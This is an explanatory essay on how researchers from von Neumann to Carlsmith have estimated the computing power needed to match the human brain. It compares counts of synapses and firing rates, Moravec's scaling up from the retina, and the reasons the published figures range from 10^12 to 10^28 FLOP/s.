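# How much computing power human-level performance requires, and what was not understood about the brain in 1996

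## What is being estimated, and in what units

Since at least the 1950s, people have tried to estimate how fast a computer would have to run to do what a human brain does. The mathematician John von Neumann put the figure at about 10^11 bits per second in a posthumous 1958 book. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020), written for the funder Open Philanthropy, lists his estimate among dozens of earlier ones.

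The number is wanted mainly for forecasting. Computers have become faster for the money at a fairly steady pace for decades. If a brain's work needs R operations per second, an affordable machine delivers C, and machines get g times faster each year, the gap closes in log(R/C) / log(g) years, which seems to give a date. In *The Revolution Yet to Happen*, Microsoft researchers Bell and Gray (1997) started from a 1996 estimate of 10^15 operations per second for the brain by Peter Cochrane, head of research at British Telecom. Processor speed was growing by 60% a year, and they concluded that computers could have the brain's capacity by 2047 if the trend held. At that growth rate, a tenfold error in the requirement moves the date by only about five years, so even a rough estimate looked useful.

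In the mid-1990s the fastest supercomputers were "within striking distance" of some of the estimates, as the roboticist Hans Moravec put it in *Power and Presence* (1998). But neuroscientists could not yet explain how the brain works, so nobody knew what program such a machine should run.

### Operations, instructions and other units

Most recent estimates count floating-point operations. A computer stores a floating-point number as significant digits and an exponent, much like scientific notation. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two such numbers. FLOP counts total operations, and FLOP/s (often written FLOPS) counts operations per second. A machine that runs at 10^15 FLOP/s for a day performs about 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP. Carlsmith's shorter account, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020),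 gives up to 10^14 FLOP/s for a V100, a graphics processor that then cost about $10,000, and about 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s for Fugaku, a supercomputer that cost about $1 billion.

A figure in FLOP/s is an estimate of how fast a computer would need to be to do the same job as the brain. The brain may do that job quite differently, so the figure does not imply that neurons do floating-point arithmetic.

Moravec and other writers of his time used an older measure, MIPS, or millions of instructions per second. An instruction is one step of a machine's program. It may do arithmetic, fetch a number from memory or compare two values, so the number of floating-point operations in a million instructions depends on the machine. Some early computers needed several instructions for one numerical operation, while later processors could do several operations in one clock cycle. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in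 *Whole Brain Emulation*, compared the two measures across several decades of computers. They found that MIPS and FLOP/s rise together (the logarithms correlate at 0.79), but that the ratio between them varies by at least a factor of a hundred. Moravec put the brain at 100 million MIPS, which is 10^14 instructions per second. Treating that as 10^14 FLOP/s is reasonable as long as no conclusion depends on a factor of ten either way.

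Neither unit fits the brain very well. For this reason, the computer scientist Ralph Merkle, in *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain* (1989), proposed replacing them with the number of synapse operations per second and the total distance that all the brain's nerve impulses travel in a second. Other authors count bits. When a later survey lists all these measures in one column, it treats a synapse operation, a bit and a FLOP as roughly equivalent, which nobody has shown.

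Besides fast arithmetic, a computer needs memory to hold data and links to move it to where the next operation will happen. The neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich, for example, did not have the 10,000 terabytes of memory needed to store the connection strengths in a brain-sized simulation, so his program regenerated the simulated anatomy at every time step. The research group AI Impacts points out in *Brain performance in TEPS* that moving data gets harder as a computer gets larger, because the number of connections grows faster than the number of processors. An estimate in FLOP/s assumes that the machine has enough memory and fast enough links to keep its processors busy, so a real computer with the right FLOP/s rating could still fall short.

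### Neurons, synapses and spikes

Nearly every estimate uses the same few facts about brain cells. The human brain contains about 86 billion neurons, which most authors round to 10^11, and a similar number of other cells. A typical neuron has a cell body, branching dendrites that receive signals, and a long axon that sends them.

The signal is electrical. Pumps in the cell's membrane keep the concentrations of sodium, potassium and chloride ions different inside and outside, which creates a voltage across the membrane. Incoming signals push the voltage up or down. If it reaches a threshold, channels in the membrane open, ions flow in, and the voltage jumps for about a thousandth of a second. This jump, called a spike, travels down the axon to the terminals at the far end, where calcium enters and can trigger the release of chemicals called neurotransmitters. These drift across a narrow gap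 and bind to receptors on the next neuron, which shifts that neuron's voltage and makes it more or less likely to spike.

Neurons signal one another at junctions called synapses. The brain has roughly 10^14 to 10^15 of them, or a thousand to ten thousand per neuron. Modellers usually represent the effect of one spike at one synapse with a single number, the synaptic weight. Weights change with experience, which is one of the main ways the brain learns.

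A neuron's firing rate is the number of spikes it sends per second. According to Moravec, a neuron can send as many as 1,000, but the average is far lower, and authors disagree about how much. Merkle used 10 per second. Carlsmith thinks 0.1 to 1 is more plausible and points out that many earlier estimates assumed higher rates. Multiplying the same number of synapses by Merkle's rate gives a total 10 to 100 times as large as multiplying it by Carlsmith's.

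This textbook picture leaves out other chemical and electrical signals and the possible role of cells other than neurons. Neuroscientists have not settled how much these matter.

### Four questions under one name

"The computing power of the brain" can mean at least four things, and readers easily mistake an answer about one for an answer about another.

One of the four is the computation that the brain *does*. It is probably the hardest to pin down, because physics doesn't determine which events count as operations. Merkle counted events at synapses. The philosopher Paul Thagard suggested in 2002 that each protein molecule might count as a processor, which raises the total by many orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Carlsmith compares the problem to asking how many bricks a steel bridge is "equivalent" to. That question has no answer until somebody says what a brick bridge must have in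 common with the steel one.

A better-defined question is how much computation would be enough to match the brain's performance, judged only by inputs and outputs. One of Carlsmith's example tasks is to read a paper submitted to *Nature* and, within a week, write a review as good as an average referee's. A machine that can do this and all other such tasks meets the standard, whether or not anything inside it resembles a neuron.

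An amount of computing power can be enough to match the brain and still be more than the minimum needed. Similarly, an engineer may know that 100,000 bricks are enough to replace the old bridge without knowing whether a cleverer design could use half as many. Carlsmith looks for a figure that is big enough, while Moravec wanted something closer to the minimum. He rated each brain by the smallest general-purpose computer that could mimic its behaviour, assuming very efficient programs that someone would first have to find.

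Another quantity is the computation needed to *simulate the brain's biology*. A whole brain emulation, the subject of Sandberg and Bostrom's study, would be a computer model of one particular brain that reproduces both its behavior and the internal chain of causes behind it. The computation required depends almost entirely on how fine the detail must be. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate 10^15 FLOP/s for a model that tracks populations of neurons and 10^43 for one that tracks single molecules.

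Moravec's figure of 10^14 instructions per second illustrates the difference between matching the brain's performance and simulating its neurons. Divided among 10^11 neurons, it allows each neuron 1,000 instructions per second, which he wrote is "probably not enough to simulate an actual neuron". In another essay, he explained that his estimate was for programs that do the work of a few hundred neurons at a time, as an edge detector does in computer vision, and that representing every neuron separately would take more computing power, "maybe a lot".

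Simulating a pocket calculator atom by atom would take far more computing power than matching its performance. To match it, a computer only has to do the sums that a person types in, and 10 FLOP/s would be ample. A small calculator contains something like 10^24 atoms. For their molecular model of the brain, Sandberg and Bostrom allowed 1,000 FLOP per molecule at each time step and 10^15 steps per second. With the same allowance for each atom, simulating the calculator would take 10^42 FLOP/s, or 10^41 times what the sums require, and the display would show the same digits. Simulating the circuits switch by switch would take something in between.

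Nobody would simulate a calculator atom by atom, because everybody knows that it does arithmetic. Someone who did not know this, and had only the calculator and a good microscope, would have trouble deciding what to leave out. Neuroscientists are in a similar position with much of the brain. Eve Marder, who studies small neural circuits, told Carlsmith that you have to know what a circuit is doing to know which details matter, and that for most parts of the brain nobody does. Ignorance about function therefore directly affects the estimate of computing power. The calculator is also an easy case because its designers made sure that the physics below the level of the switches would not affect the arithmetic. Whether the brain has a level below which details can be ignored as cleanly is an open question.

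The remaining question is how much computation it takes to *train* a machine that performs as well as a brain. Engineers train modern AI systems instead of writing their programs by hand. They run an adjustable program on many examples and change its internal numbers until it performs well. The computation used in training is a total, measured in FLOP, while the computation needed to run the finished system is a rate, measured in FLOP/s. ResNet-152, a program that classifies images, needs about 10^10 FLOP to label one picture and took about 10^19 FLOP to train, a billion times as much. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, played about five million games against itself in training. A computer that could run a human-level system might therefore be far too slow to train one. Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who made the best-known forecasts from brain estimates, both knew that hardware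 without software would not be enough, and training compute measures at least part of what it takes to produce that software.

### The published range

Published estimates range from 10^12 to 10^28 FLOP/s, according to AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS*. This range calls for some caution because AI Impacts gathered other people's figures without checking them, has not substantially reviewed the literature since 2015, and notes that some of the figures do not look credible even at first glance.

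Both ends of the range come from a table that Sandberg and Bostrom compiled. Merkle produced the lowest estimate, 10^12 to 10^14 operations per second, by scaling up from the retina. The physicist Jack Tuszynski produced the highest in 2006 by treating the components of microtubules (tiny protein tubes inside cells) as bits that switch within nanoseconds. Sandberg and Bostrom report his figure as 10^28 FLOP/s, but Carlsmith reports it as 10^21.

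Much of the spread arises because the estimates answer different questions. Merkle's retina figure and Moravec's are both about matching performance, and both lie between 10^12 and 10^14. The experts at Sandberg and Bostrom's workshop were asking how finely one would have to simulate a brain to reproduce it, and the levels of detail they found most plausible require 10^18, 10^22 and 10^25 FLOP/s. Those numbers do not contradict Moravec's, because simulating a system in detail can take far more computation than matching its performance. Tuszynski was counting physical events that may have no bearing on performance.

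Some of the disagreement is real, however. Carlsmith found that even estimates that simply multiply the number of synapses by firing rate range from about 10^12 to 10^17, mainly because they use different counts and rates. At the growth rate Bell and Gray assumed, hardware would take about 25 years to improve by those five orders of magnitude, and nearly 80 to span the full published range.

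## Counting neurons, synapses and spikes

The most common way to estimate the brain's computing power is to count its signalling events and allow some arithmetic for each one. Carlsmith calls this the mechanistic method, since it starts from the brain's mechanisms and adds up what a computer would need to model them. In its simplest form, it multiplies four numbers:

operations per second = N × S × f × k

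Here N is the number of neurons, S is the average number of synapses per neuron, f is the number of events per second at an average synapse, and k is the number of operations a computer needs for each event. An event is usually the arrival of a spike. In a small network of 1,000 neurons with 100 synapses each, where every neuron fires twice a second, spikes arrive at synapses 200,000 times a second. If each arrival takes three operations, the computer must perform 600,000 operations per second.

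Many authors start from the total number of synapses, which equals N times S, and multiply it by an average firing rate. This gives the right answer only if neurons with many synapses fire about as often as neurons with few. Most authors accept this simplification. One exception in Carlsmith's survey is a 2012 study by Martins and colleagues, which made separate estimates for different types of neuron in different regions and arrived at about 4 × 10^15 spikes through synapses per second for the whole brain.

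### The inputs of the 1990s

Kurzweil (1992) used the formula in *The Paradigms and Paradoxes of Intelligence*. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each to get 10^14 connections, then assumed 200 calculations per second for each connection, which gave 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. He estimated that the brain was about 150 million times as fast as the Ricoh RN100, a computer built to run neural networks, which could process 128 million connections per second.

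He repeated the calculation eight years later in Partisan Review (2000), with the same inputs and result. This time he explained that he counted connections because he thought the brain's calculations take place there. He granted that a neuron is a very complex cell, but held that most of its complexity serves to keep it alive. His total equals 20 billion MIPS, 200 times Moravec's figure.

According to Carlsmith's survey, Kurzweil used these numbers again in a 1999 book. In a 2005 book he kept the 10^14 connections and based the rate on a connection's "reset time", which he put at five milliseconds, allowing at most 200 actions a second. His total therefore assumes that every connection works at its maximum rate all the time. In 2012 he instead counted what he called pattern recognizers in the neocortex (most of the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer). He allowed each of them about 3,000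 calculations per cycle and 100 cycles per second, and arrived at 10^14 calculations per second.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom reached a total about ten times Kurzweil's original one in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), which he wrote in 1997 and revised the next year. He used 10^11 neurons, 5,000 synapses per neuron and an average of 100 signals per second at each synapse, which makes 5 × 10^16 signals per second. He assigned five bits to each signal and counted each bit as one operation. The product is 2.5 × 10^17 operations per second, which he gave as 10^17. Compared with Kurzweil, he assumed five times as many synapses, half the rate, and five operations per event instead of one.

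Bostrom thought the true value could not be much higher than this result but might be much lower, because the brain seems to be highly redundant. Large pools of neurons often have to fire together for a signal to stand out from the noise. Once somebody understood what such a pool does, a program might be able to do the pool's work without modelling each neuron, as Moravec assumed.

An estimate can also depend heavily on how it converts bits into operations. Bostrom multiplied by five because a signal carries about five bits. Carlsmith accepts a similar figure for the precision of a synapse (one study he cites found at least 4.7 bits), but he treats it as the size of a number that a computer can handle in a single low-precision operation, so he multiplies by one. In 1996 the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas started from 10^14 bits per second and divided by 64, because the supercomputers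 of the time packed 64 bits into each operation. His result of about 10^12 FLOP/s is the lowest estimate of this type in Carlsmith's survey. The conversions Bostrom and Freitas chose differ by a factor of 320, and neither choice draws on a measurement of the brain.

### The same formula in 2020

Carlsmith assumed that the brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses and that neurons fire an average of 0.1 to 1 times per second, so synapses receive a total of 10^13 to 10^15 spikes per second. He allowed 1 to 100 FLOP for each spike received, which gives a range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

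The table lists his inputs beside those of Kurzweil, Bostrom and Freitas. It also includes Merkle's 1989 calculation and one from 2010 by the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar, both as Carlsmith reports them.

| Estimate | Synapses | Events per synapse per second | Operations per event | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merkle, 1989 | 10^15 | 10 | 1 | 10^16 |
| Kurzweil, 1992 | 10^14 | 200 | 1 | 2 × 10^16 |
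| Freitas, 1996 | 10^13 | 10 | 1/64 | about 10^12 |
| Bostrom, 1998 | 5 × 10^14 | 100 | 5 | 2.5 × 10^17 |
| Sarpeshkar, 2010 | 2.4 × 10^14 | 5 | 50 | 6 × 10^16 |
| Carlsmith, 2020 | 10^14 to 10^15 | 0.1 to 1 | 1 to 100 | 10^13 to 10^17 |

The formula leaves out some computation that Carlsmith counts separately. Besides registering each arriving spike, a program has to work out whether the receiving neuron fires. It may have to check every neuron at every time-step, perhaps 1,000 times a second, while an average synapse receives one spike a second or fewer. Because there are at least a thousand synapses for every neuron, the program may make roughly as many of these checks as it registers spikes.

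The amount of computation each check takes depends on the model of the neuron. The simplest model Carlsmith considers uses one operation per neuron every 10 milliseconds, or 10^13 FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons. A model by Izhikevich that reproduces many known firing patterns uses 13 operations per neuron every millisecond, or about 10^15 FLOP/s in total. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, a set of equations for the ion currents through a neuron's membrane, uses 120 operations per neuron every tenth of a millisecond, or about 10^17 FLOP/s in total. Carlsmith suspects that this last model is more detailed than necessary.

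He also allows up to 100 FLOP per arriving spike for learning. His budgets for synapses, firing and learning therefore all have a maximum of 10^17. Their sum would be about three times that, but he considers the adjustment misleadingly precise. The agreement between the three budgets is weaker evidence than it looks because, as Carlsmith says, he did not work them out independently. He started with one FLOP per arriving spike and then noted how many complications an extra factor of 10 to 100 would cover.

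Kurzweil's 2 × 10^16 lies inside Carlsmith's range, and Bostrom's rounded figure is at the top of it. Large changes in the inputs offset one another, so this overlap does not mean that the later work confirmed the earlier. With Carlsmith's firing rates and their own figures for everything else, Kurzweil would have got 10^13 to 10^14, and Bostrom 2.5 × 10^14 to 2.5 × 10^15. Carlsmith's range reaches as high as their estimates because at the upper end he allows 100 operations per event, where Kurzweil allowed one and Bostrom five.

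The estimated event rate changed most, falling from 100 or 200 per second to between 0.1 and 1, a reduction of between a hundredfold and two thousandfold.

### How often neurons fire

Wang and colleagues found in 2016 that one type of neuron in slices of human cortex could fire at most 338 times per second on average. The formula uses the average firing rate across all neurons and over time, and two kinds of evidence indicate that this rate is far lower.

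One limit on how often neurons can spike is the brain's energy supply. Each spike uses a lot of energy because the cell afterwards has to pump back the ions that crossed its membrane. In 2003 the neuroscientist Peter Lennie calculated how many spikes the human cortex has the energy to produce. As Carlsmith reports Lennie's figures, the cortex consumes about 3.4 × 10^21 molecules of ATP, which cells use for energy, per minute, or 5.7 × 10^19 per second. About 13% of its energy goes to spiking, and one spike with all its consequences uses 2.4 × 10^9 molecules. Dividing the energy for spiking by the energy per spike gives roughly 3 × 10^9 spikes per second for the whole cortex. Later counts put 10 to 20 billion neurons there, so an average neuron could fire 0.15 to 0.3 times a second, compared with Lennie's own estimate of 0.16.

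Lennie then repeated the calculation with values that all tended to lower the estimated energy per spike, and got an average of 0.94 spikes per second. An average of 1.8 would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses, and 13 would take more than the whole body uses. For an average of 100 to be possible, his estimate of the energy per spike would have to be more than a hundred times too high, even in the second calculation.

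The other evidence comes from electrodes in living animals, which usually record neurons firing between 0.01 and 10 times a second. These rates may be too high as an average, because experimenters normally find cells by detecting their spikes and so tend to miss cells that rarely fire. A 2012 review by Barth and Poulet found that methods that do not select for activity point to a strong bias of this sort. In 2005, Shoham and colleagues cited an estimate that more than 90% of the neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex may be nearly silent. If electrodes pick up only the active tenth of a population, and those cells fire five times a second, the average over the whole population is about 0.5 spikes a second.

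The energy-based estimate could be wrong if spikes use less energy than Lennie thought, and the estimate from recordings could be wrong if they sample unrepresentative cells. These errors are largely independent, so the agreement between the two methods is some evidence that the average is well below 100 spikes per second. The exact figure is still uncertain. AI Impacts chose 0.1 to 2 spikes per second, and the neuroscientists Carlsmith interviewed tended to use 1 to 10. Carlsmith preferred 0.1 to 1 because he trusted the energy argument most. If the average were 10, his upper estimate would rise tenfold, to 10^18 FLOP/s.

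Lennie's figure also covers only the cortex, while most of the brain's neurons are elsewhere, including about 69 billion in the cerebellum, at the back of the brain. The cortex uses about 44% of the brain's energy, which leaves 56% for several times as many neurons. On average, each of these has less energy available than a neuron in the cortex. This makes a very high firing rate unlikely outside the cortex too, although spikes may use less energy in smaller cells.

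### Spikes or time-steps

A low firing rate reduces the total only if the computer can skip inactive synapses. Many brain simulations instead divide time into short steps and update every synapse at each step, whether or not a spike has arrived. In these simulations, the f in the formula is the number of steps per second rather than the firing rate.

The figures of the 1990s make more sense on this reading. Bostrom noted that his 100 signals per second correspond to steps of 10 milliseconds. He thought that capturing the timing of a neuron's inputs might take steps of one millisecond, which would raise the total tenfold, but he kept the lower total because his other estimates already seemed too high. Kurzweil's figure of 200 per second corresponds to steps of five milliseconds.

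Even one operation per synapse per step, with Carlsmith's 10^14 to 10^15 synapses and 1,000 steps per second, requires 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s, a thousand to ten thousand times as much as one operation per spike. Carlsmith lists counting steps instead of spikes first among the reasons his range could be too low.

Carlsmith thinks it reasonable to count spikes, because if a synapse's strength stays the same between spikes, there is nothing to compute there until the next one arrives. Ananthanarayanan and colleagues built a large simulation on this principle in 2009, updating neurons at every step but synapses only when a spike came in. Ordinary AI programs waste work multiplying by zero, which some chip designers try to avoid, but Carlsmith regards that as an engineering problem with present computers. The argument is weaker for learning, because the chemical changes that adjust a synapse's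 strength may continue between spikes, and a program might have to keep track of them.

### Recounting the cells

Researchers have also improved the count of neurons, with much less effect. Azevedo, Herculano-Houzel and colleagues published the standard modern figure in 2009. They dissolved brain tissue into an even suspension of cell nuclei, stained the neurons' nuclei with a marker, and counted samples under a microscope. They found 86.1 billion neurons, give or take 8.1 billion, and 84.6 billion other cells in the adult male brain.

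Replacing 100 billion neurons with 86 billion lowers the product by 14% if the number of synapses per neuron stays the same. Kurzweil's estimate of 2 × 10^16 becomes 1.7 × 10^16.

The correction was much larger for the other cells, most of which are glia, which neuroscientists traditionally regarded as support for neurons. Glia had been thought to outnumber neurons ten to one, but the new counts put the ratio at about one to one. The formula doesn't include glia, so this changes none of the estimates in the table, but it matters to anyone who thinks glia should be included. If modelling each one took as much computation as modelling a neuron, adding glia would have multiplied the computation needed to model cells by eleven under the old ratio, but roughly doubles it under the new one.

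Synapses are harder to count than cells. They are 200 to 500 nanometres across, so researchers need an electron microscope to see them, and in human brains they begin to decay soon after death. Estimates usually range from 10^14 to 10^15, and AI Impacts puts the number at 1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14. Kurzweil's and Bostrom's figures both lie within the usual range, so later work has given little reason to change them. The number is still uncertain by up to a factor of ten, which is far more than the correction to the number of neurons.

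The synapse count and the firing rate may not be independent. Each spike uses energy at every synapse it reaches, and Carlsmith suggests that a brain with 10,000 synapses per neuron might not have enough energy for the higher firing rates. If so, the top of his range combines two values that cannot both be true.

### Operations per event

Counting can in principle settle three of the four inputs: the number of neurons, the number of synapses and the rate of spikes. Better microscopes and electrodes should narrow these down. The fourth input is the number of operations a computer needs each time a spike arrives, and better instruments will not settle it because it depends on which of the spike's effects matter to what the brain does.

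Carlsmith's lower figure of one FLOP comes from the simplest model, in which the program only adds the synapse's weight to the voltage of the receiving neuron. In artificial neural networks, a program usually multiplies each input by a weight before adding it, which makes two operations. But a spike either arrives or does not, so the multiplication would always be by one or zero, and the program can leave it out.

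Sarpeshkar reached his figure of 50 by including more: one operation for the weight, at least 10 for learning, and 40 to reproduce how the effect of a spike rises and fades over about 20 milliseconds. Most of his total of 6 × 10^16 FLOP/s therefore depends on whether that time course matters. Two of the experts Carlsmith consulted thought a model could probably summarise it with little computation or omit it altogether. Carlsmith's upper figure of 100 covers Sarpeshkar's 50 and leaves some room for processes that nobody has thought to include.

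With Carlsmith's counts, one operation per spike gives a total of 10^13 to 10^15 FLOP/s, and 100 operations give 10^15 to 10^17. The number of operations per spike therefore changes the total by two orders of magnitude, as much as the synapse count and the firing rate do together. The number could also be higher than 100. In his 2005 book, Kurzweil also gave an upper estimate for simulating a particular person's brain, in which he allowed 1,000 calculations for each event at a synapse to cover interactions between inputs in the dendrites. With the same neurons, connections and rate as before, this raised his total from 10^16 to 10^19.

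## Estimates from the retina, from energy use and from communication

The functional method, as Carlsmith calls it, starts with a part of the brain whose job a computer program can already do. The estimator works out how fast a computer must be to run that program, then multiplies by the size of the whole brain relative to the part. This avoids having to decide how many operations to count for each spike. If the program does the same job, it doesn't matter which cells and chemicals the brain uses to do it.

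### Moravec's retina estimate

Moravec, who had long experience of programming robots to see, based his estimate on the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. He chose it because neuroscientists understood it better than most neural tissue, and because robot vision programs already did something similar to what it does (Moravec, 1998, *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*).

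The retina has about 100 million neurons. Light-sensitive cells pass signals through several kinds of intermediate cell to about a million ganglion cells, whose axons form the optic nerve. Each ganglion cell covers one small patch of the image. It signals a difference in brightness across the patch, which indicates an edge, or a change over time, which indicates motion. Moravec therefore counted a million detections per image. He estimated that the retina processes about ten images a second, because people cannot tell separate frames apart much faster than that.

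A program can find an edge by comparing the brightness of a point with that of the points around it. Multiplying each point in a seven-by-seven square by a weight and adding up the results, for example, takes 49 multiplications and 48 additions. In Moravec's experience, one edge or motion detection took about 100 instructions. The rest is multiplication:

100 instructions × 1,000,000 detections × 10 images per second = 10^9 instructions per second (1,000 MIPS)

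10^9 × 100,000 = 10^14 instructions per second (100 million MIPS)

The 100,000 is Moravec's ratio of the brain's volume, 1,500 cubic centimetres, to that of the retina.

Moravec offered two cross-checks, but neither adds much evidence. One used Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its special chips did the work of a 3-million-MIPS general-purpose computer, about a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of 1/30, but he had no separate evidence for this. If the brain's computing power were a hundred times greater, the required efficiency would be 1/3,000, which is no easier to rule out.

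The other check used memory. At one byte per synapse, 10^14 synapses hold 100 million megabytes. Computers have usually had about one megabyte of memory for each MIPS, which again gives 100 million MIPS. Moravec explained this ratio by saying that computer buyers want a machine that can run through its whole memory in about a second. He also listed machines with very different ratios, such as video processors and time-lapse cameras, so there is little reason to expect a brain to have the usual one.

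Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children* gave a lower total of about 10^13 operations per second, as the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky recounts in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. Carlsmith traces the same retina figure of 10^9 to that book, so the whole difference must come from the scaling. The lower total implies that the brain does 10,000 times as much computing as the retina, instead of 100,000 times. The brain has roughly 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina and, on Moravec's measure, 100,000 times its volume. By 1998 he was scaling by volume alone, but the 1988 factor of 10,000 is midway between the two ratios on a logarithmic scale. It may have been a compromise, which would fit his remark in the book that the retina's neurons are smaller and more tightly packed than average, making a plain count of neurons misleading.

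Merkle made a similar calculation in 1989 with different inputs. He assumed 100 additions for each ganglion cell, repeated 100 times a second rather than Moravec's ten, which gave 10^10 operations per second for the retina. He then scaled this up to the whole brain by the number of neurons. The textbook he used put that number between 10^10 and 10^12, so his estimate was 10^12 to 10^14 operations per second. With the modern count of 86 billion neurons, the same calculation gives about 10^13.

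### Whether a program does the retina's job

The journal that published Moravec's article also published readers' comments and his replies in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, which begins with comments by the economist Robin Hanson (1998). One reader, Paul Hughes, objected that Moravec had treated neurons as simple switches. Hughes wrote that if the microtubules inside them also compute, the estimate must rise by at least two orders of magnitude. Moravec answered that he had started from what the whole retina does, not from neurons, so his result already includes whatever microtubules contribute, "unless the retina provides results no one yet suspects".

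This is a good answer to Hughes, and it applies equally to glia, dendrites and any other mechanism that a count of synapses might miss. But the exception matters, because the retina does more than detect edges and motion. Carlsmith takes several examples from a 2010 review by the neuroscientists Gollisch and Meister, and is not sure how many of them were known when Moravec wrote:

- Light-sensitive cells respond with a delay, so the retina's signals should lag behind a moving object. The retina anticipates the motion and compensates.
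- During a regular series of flashes, ganglion cells fall into step with the rhythm. If a flash fails to come, some of them signal its absence.
- The light around us varies by about nine orders of magnitude in the course of a day, while a spiking neuron can represent only about two. The retina has to keep adjusting its sensitivity.
- When the eye jumps from one point to another, the image sweeps across the retina for tens of milliseconds and is useless. The retina helps to suppress vision during the jump.

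Gollisch and Meister expected that more functions remained to be found. Moravec's figure of ten images a second may also be too low, because people can see a light flicker at up to about 50 flashes a second, as he acknowledged in 1988.

Carlsmith used artificial neural networks trained to predict when ganglion cells spike to estimate how much computation a fuller model of the retina might need. Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2019) recorded from salamander retinas exposed to natural images. Their network's predictions correlated with the recordings at above 0.7, compared with about 0.8 for the reliability of the cells themselves. The network would need about 2.2 × 10^10 FLOP/s to predict the output of 2,500 cells, or roughly 10^7 per cell. Batty and colleagues (2017) worked with primate cells. Their network captured about 80% of the variation that the images could explain, and Carlsmith estimates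 that it needs 10^8 FLOP/s per cell.

Multiplying these per-cell figures by a million ganglion cells gives 10^13 and 10^14 FLOP/s for one retina. These totals are 10,000 and 100,000 times higher than Moravec's estimate of 10^9, which amounts to only 1,000 instructions per second for each ganglion cell.

These estimates are probably much too high for the retina's job. The computation per cell depends heavily on how many cells share the early layers of the network, which do most of the computation. The salamander network needs about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s even to predict a single cell, so the computation per cell falls by a factor of about 2,000 between one cell and 2,500, and Carlsmith had no firm basis for choosing how many cells to assume. The two teams also tried to reproduce spikes, which is a stricter task than extracting the same information from an image. The image classifier EfficientNet-B2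 needs only about 10^10 FLOP/s to label ten pictures a second. Each picture has twenty times as many pixels as the salamander network's input, and the classifier presumably has to detect edges before it can classify the object.

The spike-predicting networks, however, leave out some of what the retina does. Their inputs are small and black-and-white, and neither network adapts to changing light, although Meister told Carlsmith that a simple model with three variables could handle that. They also predict each cell separately, while the brain may use correlations between cells. Barak Pearlmutter, whom Carlsmith also consulted, expected Moravec's figures for robot vision to be accurate. If he was right, edge and motion detection take about as much computation as Moravec thought. It is unclear whether everything else the retina does could take thousands of times more, but Carlsmith would find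 that somewhat surprising.

### Whether the brain computes as densely as the retina

In his second step, Moravec assumes that a cubic millimetre of brain does as much computation as a cubic millimetre of retina. Anders Sandberg, who later co-wrote the study of whole brain emulation, questioned this in the 1998 commentary. The retina is highly optimised, has a stereotyped layout and must be flat to work, whereas the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network that might compute a good deal more in the same space. Sandberg also preferred to scale by neurons, since tissues differ too much for volumes to be comparable. Taking the brain to have 10^11 to 10^12 neurons, he estimated that it was 1,000 to 10,000 times as large as the retina and concluded that Moravec's total could be one or two orders of magnitude too small. He seems to have got the direction wrong, because replacing Moravec's factor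 of 100,000 with 1,000 or 10,000 lowers the total to between 10^12 and 10^13.

Moravec replied that evolution can build two small neurons or one twice as large with the same materials and energy, so it should maximise the computation it gets from a given volume, regardless of the number of neurons. A neuron with ten thousand synapses might do the work of fifty neurons with fifty synapses each. He agreed that the retina is untypical and said he would use another structure if he had a convincing program to compare it with. He could not say whether using the retina made his estimate too high or too low. It would be too high if evolution packed more computation into the retina than into average brain tissue, which it may have done because vision is so important and a transparent retina has to be so thin. It would be too low if the need for transparency ruled out better designs that the rest of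 the brain could use.

Moravec's figures work out to 10 instructions per second for each neuron in the retina and 1,000 for each neuron in the brain as a whole, so the average neuron in the brain would have to do a hundred times as much work as one in the retina. The difference in synapse counts makes this more plausible. Carlsmith cites a figure of about a billion synapses for the retina, or ten per neuron, compared with 1,000 to 10,000 per neuron in the brain. Per synapse, Moravec's figures come to one instruction per second in the retina and 0.1 to 1 in the brain.

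A more basic disagreement is about how big the retina is. Moravec described it as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick. In a 2008 version of the estimate, quoted in the Foresight Institute's *early retirement how soon*, he compared weights and gave 0.02 grams for the retina's "processing circuitry", which makes the brain 75,000 times heavier. Sarpeshkar, whose count of operations per synapse appeared in the last section, gives the retina an area of 25 square centimetres and a weight of 0.4 grams. That makes the brain only about 4,000 times as heavy and lowers Moravec's total from 10^14 to 4 × 10^12.

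Carlsmith calculated how each choice of scale would change the total. The whole-brain figures below are in instructions per second in the Moravec column and FLOP/s in the other two.

| Scaled by | Brain relative to retina | From Moravec (retina 10^9) | From the salamander network (10^13) | From the primate network (10^14) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 10^3 to 10^4 | 10^12 to 10^13 | 10^16 to 10^17 | 10^17 to 10^18 |
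| Energy use | 4 × 10^3 | 4 × 10^12 | 4 × 10^16 | 4 × 10^17 |
| Volume or mass | 4 × 10^3 to 10^5 | 4 × 10^12 to 10^14 | 4 × 10^16 to 10^18 | 4 × 10^17 to 10^19 |
| Synapses | 10^5 to 10^6 | 10^14 to 10^15 | 10^18 to 10^19 | 10^19 to 10^20 |

The totals run from 10^12 to 10^20. The choice of scale accounts for up to three of those eight orders of magnitude, and the other five come from different views of what a retina does. Better anatomical data could settle the size of the retina but would not show which scale to use.

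Several of the retina specialists whom Carlsmith interviewed were fairly comfortable with scaling up from the retina to the whole brain. Meister saw nothing especially simple about the retina, which probably has a hundred types of cell and uses almost every known neurotransmitter. The most serious difference seems to be that the retina changes much less with experience than the rest of the brain, so even a perfect artificial retina might reveal little about how much computation learning requires. Its signals also flow mostly in one direction, while neurons in the cortex have more connections and more loops. Carlsmith treats the totals from the two networks as weak evidence that his range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s could be too low.

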